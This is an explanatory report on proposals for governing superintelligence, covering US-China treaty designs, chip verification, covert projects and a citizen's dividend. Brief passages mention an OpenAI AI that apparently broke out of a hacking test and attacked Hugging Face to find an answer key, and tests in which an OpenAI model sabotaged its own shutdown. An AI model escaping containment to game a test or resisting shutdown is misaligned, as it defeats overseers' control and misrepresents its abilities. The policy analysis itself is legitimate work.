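# Comprehensive plans for governing advanced AI: international agreement, verification, covert projects and redistribution

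## Why these plans combine several measures

Comprehensive plans for governing advanced AI propose how states could manage the arrival of AI systems that outperform people at most work. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Nobody has built such a system, though several companies are trying to. The most comprehensive plan combines an agreement between the United States and China with inspections of AI chips, limits on the pace of development, defences against secret projects, and payments to people whose work AI takes over.

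These plans combine several measures partly because the dangers differ in kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, named five dangers in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In rising order of concern, they are misuse by terrorists and criminals, the loss of nearly all jobs, war between great powers, the concentration of power in whoever commands the AI, and the loss of human control over it. On loss of control, he discussed an incident from that month in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a hacking test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answer key. A measure against one danger may have no effect on another, or may make it worse. For example, a single international laboratory might end the race between countries but leave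 enormous power with a few people.

### How AI systems improve

Developers train an AI model using an automated process that adjusts numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. A leading model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Running a finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal. This is part of why they doubt that developers will learn to make a superintelligence safe before they build one.

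Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and developing a leading model takes thousands of them. Governments can count these chips because they are physical objects that few factories can make.

Algorithmic progress also matters, because it produces more capable AI from the same compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of about threefold progress a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes C operations of training today would take C/3 next year and C/3^t after t years. A training run that fills 10,000 chips now would fit on about 370 in three years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, which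 is close to two years of progress at the usual rate.

AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI. If they came to do all of it, each generation could speed up work on the next, and progress might become very rapid, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Kokotajlo's median is the end of 2028. He bases it partly on the growing length of the programming tasks that AI can finish alone and partly on AI companies' revenue growth. The best counter-argument he knows is that AI still needs many more examples than a person does to learn a new task, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate examples in bulk.

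### The race dilemma

A government that took the risks of advanced AI seriously could order its own companies to slow down, but foreign developers could then catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Each government may prefer that both slow down rather than both race, but it fares worst if it slows down alone. Without some way to check on the other side, both have reason to keep going.

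Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state has reason to fear a rival's advanced AI whether or not the rival can control it, because an uncontrolled AI endangers everyone and a controlled one may make the rival strong enough to dominate everyone else.

The six-month figure covers only the time China would need to catch up, though, and pulling ahead may be much harder. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. He also told 80,000 Hours that China would take negotiations more seriously if the United States had already imposed burdensome rules on its own industry. If he is right, the dilemma remains, but the first country to act gives up less than the usual picture of a race suggests.

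### Three plans

The fullest response to the dilemma is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They recommend what they call Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China that, in the scenario, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the two governments strike a deal in 2029. They halt the development of new models for about six months while they set up inspections. Developers start scaling up again in January 2030, at roughly the pace of past decades. By the mid-2030s their models match top human experts in almost every profession, and the two countries hold AI at that level while vast numbers of these models work on making more capable ones safe. Around 2040 governments trust AI enough to give it the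 final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

The MIRI agreement is a draft treaty from November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and forbid research that makes general AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. The restrictions could end once researchers had, among other things, several years of success in alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it.

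*Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They assume that states will keep competing, and do not believe a voluntary pause by industry could change that. Under their plan, states would deter one another from bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They would also keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and build up their own chip factories, armed forces and economies. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists without any treaty, but they recommend openness about data centres to keep deterrence stable.

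### How the parts depend on one another

If two countries simply promised each other not to train models above a certain size, neither would believe the promise. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they make inspection part of the treaty from the start. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the AI 2040 scenario but speaks for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes the scenario's approach. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into registered data centres, where the chips are declared and open to inspection by the other party.

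Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% might still be enough for a covert project, which would develop AI secretly on undeclared chips. The danger depends on how many chips escape inspection, not on their share of the world total. Scher and colleagues make this point against proposals to track only newly made chips, since registering new chips does not reduce the number already outside inspection.

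The missing 1.5% therefore limits how long the arrangement can work. Alexander reports the team's estimate that a covert project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The estimate comes from the team's own model, and in a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Much depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a fixed stock of hidden chips could do training that would take about 240 times as many chips with today's methods.

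That arithmetic is why both treaty plans restrict research as well as chips. Scher and his co-authors would ban the relevant research outright. Plan A would publish almost all AI research for safety and oversight, even though a covert project would learn from it. It therefore aims to limit algorithmic progress and have most improvement come from ever larger numbers of registered chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

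This choice protects against cheating but makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that by the time an agreement failed, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as at the signing, and a resumed race would run faster than the one the agreement had prevented. The follow-up post estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same holds in the other direction, ten times the compute would make it about six times faster. The proposed remedy is to destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses. The MIRI agreement has a milder form of the problem, since it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke out of the agreement might move quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and the industry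 that makes them could stretch the delay to a decade or more.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander cites two agreements that failed. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, he says, barely lasted two years. He therefore concludes that governments should get what they want from a slowdown within a decade or two.

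The wish to finish in time is also why a plan about chips deals with income. Under Plan A, AI keeps improving up to the level of top experts and spreads through the economy, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo's worry is political as much as material, because governments have less reason to care about citizens who no longer contribute to the economy or the army. The plan therefore includes a citizen's dividend, a regular payment to every citizen funded by the output of AI. A complete halt would make the need less urgent but would not remove it, because he expects that even today's models, with no further improvement, would change society over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

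### The alternatives to Plan A

The scenario compares its proposal with other courses a US president might take around 2029. Under Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can and hand more and more of the work to AI. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the government adds safeguards, but only as many as it can without falling behind China, which amounts to a few months' delay. Plan B keeps those safeguards and adds action against China, possibly including sabotage of its AI projects. Each of these plans has its own short scenario, and in all three the two countries fail to reach a deal because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

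Plan S, for "shut it all down", would halt all progress at the frontier of AI for at least a few years, and in some versions for decades. The MIRI agreement is one such plan. Kokotajlo would favour Plan S over Plan A if he became convinced that a deal could stay stable for decades.

*Suggestions For Further Work* has three more candidates that the team considers potentially competitive with Plan A:

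- Domestic-first Plan A: the United States regulates its own companies strictly enough to bring the risk of an AI takeover down to an acceptable level, and turns to an international deal later if it still needs one.
- GPU Arms Control: countries agree to limit their stock of AI chips, or the rate at which they add to it, much as they once limited weapons.
- CERN for AI: one international project develops the most capable AI, and regulation keeps every other project well behind it.

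### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, but most of it reads like a year-by-year forecast. The group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which Kevin Frazier explained on a Lawfare podcast as testing a policy by describing in detail how it might work in practice. The argument for the method is that a plan stated in general terms can hide contradictions that become clear when someone has to specify what happens in 2031 and who agrees to it. Several of the dependencies described above are of this kind.

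A drawback is that the scenario presents forecasts and hopes in the same way. Alexander says it stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the key recommendations are advice and that everything else is by default a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. He granted that the team could have made this clearer, and the rule has exceptions. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the 2040 handover for the sake of the narrative, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AI systems of the day advised it. The citizen's dividend is part recommendation and part prediction. The team recommends the payment and some share of it for people abroad, but in the story foreigners receive less than Americans because the team thinks a US government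 would do that. Kokotajlo would like the amounts to be equal in the long run.

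## What states would agree to, and whether they would sign

In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China agree on joint rules for advanced AI in 2029, and other governments join later. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits. He thinks the deal could work without them, because no other country can do much with advanced AI and every company that designs or makes the chips is in the United States, China or a client state.

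Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models under their own countries' regulators, and the two governments create no global regulator. The countries share a limit on how capable models may be, which they raise together. Under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, training code, methods and results are public, but companies keep the model weights secure. US officials can therefore read Chinese research directly instead of relying on the Chinese government to report it.

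This design depends heavily on national regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Chinese agencies may lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. The two bodies that lead on AI there enforce rules in campaigns that follow the wishes of the state or the Party. The post does not think this would necessarily make a treaty fail. Under Plan A, foreigners could see a violation for themselves, but somebody in China would still have to stop it.

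### The MIRI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also starts with the United States and China, but it specifies much more of the machinery. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, goes through its fifteen articles one by one. In outline:

- Articles I and II ban the development of superintelligence and define the terms, including the size of training run that needs approval and the size that nobody may attempt.
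- Article III sets up the governing bodies.
- Articles IV to VII limit training, gather AI chips in monitored facilities, track the production of new ones and let inspectors check their use.
- Articles VIII and IX restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspection, and provide ways to check that researchers comply.
- Article X deals with intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.
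- Articles XI and XII cover disputes and the steps that countries may take against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, up to military strikes.
- Articles XIII to XV cover tests of new models, revision of the treaty and withdrawal.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, though they can admit more. The Council sets policy and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose specialists maintain the detailed rules. Council members must all agree on any new measure, and each can veto the specialists' decisions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

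The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus. Other countries may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt their recommendations. A country outside the Council would be signing a text that the United States and China could later rewrite.

A government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can demand more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the actions in Article XII. A country may leave on twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the nuclear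 Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership in an agreement. Scher and colleagues would follow the precedent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

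Under the unanimity rule, the existing limits stay in force when the two founders disagree. Neither government can loosen the treaty alone, but either can block a permanent tightening, even if better methods have made small training runs more dangerous. The rule works worst when the founders suspect each other, because a short-notice inspection needs the Council's consensus, and so, apparently, does a finding that someone broke the treaty. On that wording, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use their own intelligence services as well, and they accept that no agreement can stop a country from taking whatever protective action it considers necessary.

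### A dispute in 2031

Plan A has no council. One episode in the scenario shows how its governments would handle a disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from fairly little data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice.

The method would be worth a great deal of money. But developers justify releasing a model with tests they ran beforehand, and those tests could become worthless if the model picks up new abilities after release. The method would also help covert projects. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. After bargaining, threats and yelling on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one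 too. Their regulators work out the details.

The AI Futures Project draws from this the general rule that a training practice gets banned everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

Transparency helps in this story because it reveals the disagreement while the results are still preliminary and lets each president check that the other keeps the ban. It does not determine who gives way. If Xi had refused, the American president could have accepted the research, offered something in exchange or threatened to end the deal, which would put both countries' newer data centres at risk. The ban also comes after publication, so any covert project already has the early results.

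In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn objects that this is only half of a deal. 1a3orn finds that Plan A has detailed arrangements for seeing how the other side uses its chips and for destroying them, but almost nothing on how the two countries would decide what uses to allow. Agreements usually limit what is left to raw bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results from a contest of power. Without something similar, 1a3orn suggests, the plan could lead to regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

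1a3orn doubts the authors could easily fill the gap. With only two members, nobody can break a tie, and neither member would be happy to give other countries the deciding vote. There is also little reason to expect bargaining between powerful governments to produce wise decisions. Yet in the scenario it does, as the governments pause AI progress at one point and make sure that publicly released models are bad at AI research. 1a3orn cannot tell whether the authors predict such decisions or only hope for them.

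Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and that he thought it had made the right choice. He said the team would adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one that worked. Without one, he argued, governments would have to muddle through case by case, but public research and the threat to each other's compute would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

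1a3orn answered that the missing procedure makes governments less likely to sign. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas the danger of giving a rival power over one's economy is definite. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A country that depended less on AI chips could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the only warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

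Kokotajlo is probably right that Plan A would be better than no deal, since without one, governments would have the same dispute with less information. But 1a3orn's main point is about what a cautious government would want to know before signing, and Kokotajlo doesn't address that by comparing the plan with no deal.

Under the MIRI agreement, continual learning would probably count as restricted research, so the Chinese company would have to report an accidental discovery and stop. Any training run above 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the size the treaty bans outright, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Xi would therefore have to persuade the American president to allow the method, rather than the president having to persuade Xi to ban it.

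That default works because the MIRI agreement is meant to stop progress. Plan A is meant to let AI improve under supervision, so its governments have to keep deciding which improvements to permit. If every new method needed both countries' consent, either could halt the whole programme. A compromise might be to borrow the emergency rule and let either government suspend a method for thirty days while experts from both sides examined it. The presidents might still disagree, but they would have a deadline and a shared set of findings.

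### What each side would gain

Alexander explains why the team thinks both governments might want a deal. In the scenario, the United States has had several shocks by the late 2020s like Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in early 2026, and its government becomes convinced that it cannot control the situation while the race continues. China has similar fears about the speed of change and the risk of extinction, and an enforced tie would suit it because it also believes it is losing.

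The reasons are stronger on the Chinese side, because a tie costs the leader its lead. A small calculation shows what would have to be true for both to sign. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to either country, while losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that destroys both. Let c be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Let a be America's estimate of its own chance of winning if no catastrophe happens, and b China's estimate of its own chance. Racing is then worth (1 − c)a to the United States and (1 − c)b to China. A deal divides the future into two shares that add up to 1, and each country signs only if its share is worth more than racing. A division that satisfies both exists when

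(1 − c)(a + b) < 1

If both countries think the United States has an 80% chance of winning, then a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, and any risk of catastrophe makes some deal possible, though it may not be an even split. If c is 10%, which Scher and colleagues say is close to many experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, the United States would want more than 72% of the future and China more than 18%. The United States would accept an even split only if c were above 37.5%. If China rated its own chances at 60% while the United States still rated its own at 80%, no division would satisfy both unless c were above about 29%.

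These percentages for winning are invented, and the calculation leaves out how either side could hold the other to its share as their relative strength changed. Still, it helps distinguish terms that could favour one side too much from the easily confused problem that both sides could be too confident of winning.

The newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026) that Plan A attracts China with the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept: access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. A deal that kept a decisive American lead, however, would look to Beijing like containment. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, he argues, but they would still have to agree on who keeps the lead and who sets the limits.

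In the calculation, a 75–25 split would satisfy both countries when c is 10%, but it is hard to see how a treaty could deliver one. A shared ceiling on AI capabilities produces a tie, and a lower ceiling for China would be the containment that Friedman describes. Negotiators would probably have to compensate the United States with something other than AI, or offer China a smaller prize, such as the conditional relief from export controls that Friedman suggests.

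Friedman also doubts that China's leaders will want a deal once they understand what is at stake. They might still prefer less capable AI that they control to a share in a consortium that exposes sensitive research, constrains the armed forces and weakens the Party.

He has a similar complaint about the American side. In the scenario, a president rapidly takes charge of private laboratories and data centres, but Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. He says Plan A in effect assumes that the United States can command industry as China does, and that China is as open to audit as the United States.

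Alexander sees Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as client states, but Friedman thinks their governments would also bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The Netherlands has a strong position because, as MIRI notes, the leading chip factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The founders' control of the chip supply therefore looks less secure than Alexander suggests, though these countries might still join.

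Plan A assumes a wise American government. The AI Futures Project can defend this assumption on the grounds that Plan A is a recommendation, which it gives only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. But the scenario is also meant to test whether the plan could work, and the assumption removes the American half of the bargaining problem from that test.

### Would China cheat, and does it need a deal?

The American defence writers Dodge and Hochberg (2026) largely share the AI Futures Project's view of China's interests, agreeing that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They reach the opposite conclusion, that the United States should refuse an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy on 13 July, they predict that China would sign and then cheat. They expect American companies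 to comply because US courts enforce treaties, but think the Party would make sure that China's side did not.

Their most useful historical example is the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. If that is right, better inspections would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to act on what the inspectors found.

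Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI does not suit the kind of arms control in which countries count weapons and cap their number. A missile is a weapon wherever it stands. An AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector who counted equipment would see no difference. They add that chips, model weights and talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. (The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

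The point about models is fair, but neither Plan A nor the MIRI agreement depends on counting models to tell good ones from bad. Both start with the chips. So do Dodge and Hochberg, who recommend strict export controls and describe hardware as the most visible part of the supply chain. Their evidence of smuggling is a bigger problem for all three proposals. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. If smugglers can evade export controls, they could also evade a treaty, although under a treaty the Chinese government would at least have agreed to let inspectors look for the chips.

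Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China the technology and go "as quickly as possible" rather than make a deal. In the calculation, this makes sense only if c is low. But they also describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and say that AI weapons are developing something like a mind of their own. They do not explain how going faster would keep such systems under control.

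If Dodge and Hochberg are wrong that China is far behind, the team's account of why China would sign is also doubtful. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of chip. The American lead might shrink. Even if it lasted, it might not bring dominance, or China might not see that dominance coming. Before signing, a confident, rising China would have to decide within a few years that it needed "one of the most invasive deals in world history" to avoid defeat.

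Kokotajlo conceded that the team's argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time. If China's confidence rises by as much as America's falls, their combined confidence, a + b, stays the same and they are no closer to agreement, although the terms that would satisfy them shift towards China.

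American pressure might lower China's confidence. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 6 October, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten throttling to bring Beijing to a mutual agreement. This could make racing look less attractive to China if the deal offers it something better than second place. The threat could also backfire. Friedman points out that the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, so pressure might persuade Beijing to depend less on foreigners rather than trust them with inspections.

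### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. This is close to the domestic-first version of Plan A.

A domestic-first policy rejects the claim that America has to wait for China, but it leaves open whether China will slow down later. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears it will not. He found that many people who defend American AI strategy this way admit they know little about China, so he asked a dozen experts.

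Besides making an invitation more credible, American rules might slow China directly, if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any slowdown, but they support his claim by arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. A company can catch up quickly by learning from its rivals' models, but it has less to learn from them once it has caught up.

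Starting with domestic rules would also ease the problem of decision procedures. The two governments could argue about particular changes to rules that American companies already followed, instead of having to settle every principle in the abstract.

The drawback is that the United States would give up some of its lead over China before it got anything in return. Scher and colleagues and 1a3orn estimate that lead at six to eight months. If American rules slowed developers by more than that, and Chinese developers could lead as well as follow, the United States would fall behind and China would have little reason to adopt similar rules. Washington could reduce the risk by making its strictest rules depend on Chinese participation, but that would bring back some of the original dilemma.

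The domestic route needs no treaty, so the US Senate would not have to approve one, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law, and companies could still challenge that law in court.

### The talks so far

The United States and China are already talking about AI, but their talks cover much less than either plan requires. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held fourteen rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and international security since October 2019. Some of that effort went into three reports on terminology.

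Official contacts between the US and China increased in September 2026. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments had discussed AI during trade consultations. Xi was about to visit Washington. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published in TIME the next day, Campbell (2026) wrote that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

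Xi met Trump in Washington that week. According to China's account, reported on 25 September in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. China's State Council confirmed this in nearly the same words on 26 September; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

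The dialogue concerns AI in general, though its name suggests something more ambitious. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it with "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

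Neither statement's description of the dialogue includes limits on training, a count of chips or inspections. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump also said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". If he does, the domestic-first approach is no closer to happening than a treaty.

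Both governments have nevertheless described the talks as worthwhile. On 28 September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's description of the dialogue in those words. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed. He said the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident. In the remarks Sputnik reported, he did not say whether the November exchange had taken place.

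A similar channel appears early in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips at home. Next they would connect senior officials through secure channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance and disclose what their most important systems can do. Only then would they negotiate limits that each could verify. Friedman, who rejects Plan A as a starting point, also recommends crisis hotlines and advance notifications, followed by narrow obligations that either side could reverse. Both supporters and critics of a treaty would therefore set up the incident channel, but the two governments have not yet announced the advance notice of training runs that would come with it.

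## Finding and registering the world's AI chips

Neither government could verify a limit on training, or even an advance notice of a training run, without knowing where the other's chips are. Both treaty plans therefore start by locating the chips. Inspectors would count new chips at the factory, trace the millions that companies have already sold, and bring both under monitoring in registered data centres.

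### New chips

A handful of companies control each stage of production. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. One online commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather have governments control chips, factories and lithography machines than research, because the hardware and factories are physical objects.

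New chips are simplest to count at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting factories to find out how many chips they produce. Under Plan A, auditors would also make sure that every new chip goes to a registered data centre.

Inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with its supplies. A plant cannot make more chips than its lithography machines can print, and advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The think tank IFP describes this memory as a critical component that China needs. As long as China buys some of its machines and memory abroad, inspectors could use foreign sales records to roughly estimate the most chips SMIC could make in secret. This estimate would become less useful as Chinese suppliers improved.

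In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Customers would need government permission to resell chips. He compares this with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He points out that the Trump administration introduced similar rules in January 2026. Chipmakers must now verify their customers' identities, ensure that those customers verify their own buyers, and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips end up.

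Plan A exempts phones and laptops. It estimates that training one leading model on them would take 5–10% of the world's supply, which no government could assemble secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would reconsider the exemption and might cap production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s even without an AI boom, so Plan A would probably need one of these measures before 2040.

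### Chips already sold

Nvidia has disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimates the same shipments from Nvidia's accounts by splitting each quarter's revenue among the chip models and dividing each share by the model's estimated price. An inspector could compare such totals with what countries declare, but the totals do not show where any of the chips are.

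In an appendix to the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues describe how to find the world's AI chips. Owners would have to report any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Officials would check these reports against several years of sales records from chip designers and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records.

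Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the substations, the transmission lines and the waste heat. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites would detect that work too. A cheat might instead put a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter.

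Smaller clusters are harder to see from above, so the search for them relies more on people. Officials could reward informers, pose as black-market buyers, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Governments could also pay owners to hand in their chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair.

The treaty sets deadlines according to how quickly a cluster could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the size it bans. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a cluster of N H100s would need about 10^9/N seconds.

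| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned size | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | none |

On all but the largest clusters, a run that began on the treaty's first day would reach the banned size at about the deadline. The largest could reach it within hours, so Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking them before the treaty takes effect. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.

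Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with added monitoring and security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to shared secure facilities, and foreign inspectors would accompany the larger shipments. The owners would keep their property and could go on running existing models.

Plan A follows much the same procedure, but it also requires the data centres to be very secure against cyberattack and eventually to have software that lets either government stop the chips. It allows less time as well. On MIRI's timetable, the scenario's six-month halt would be long enough to register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents but not all the smaller ones.

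### Where the 98.5% comes from

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander's reasons in *Introducing Plan A* are that most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The first reason is strong. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI and about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If outside researchers can do this without visiting the site, a government with spy satellites and a right to inspect should miss very few sites of that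 size.

But a country that wanted to hide chips would avoid building such a site. A hundred thousand H100s in one place would draw 70 megawatts, a quarter of Horinger's capacity. If the same chips were spread over a hundred buildings, each building would draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues consider satellites only somewhat useful for finding clusters of that size, and do not rely on electricity monitoring. The search would then depend mostly on sales records and on people willing to talk.

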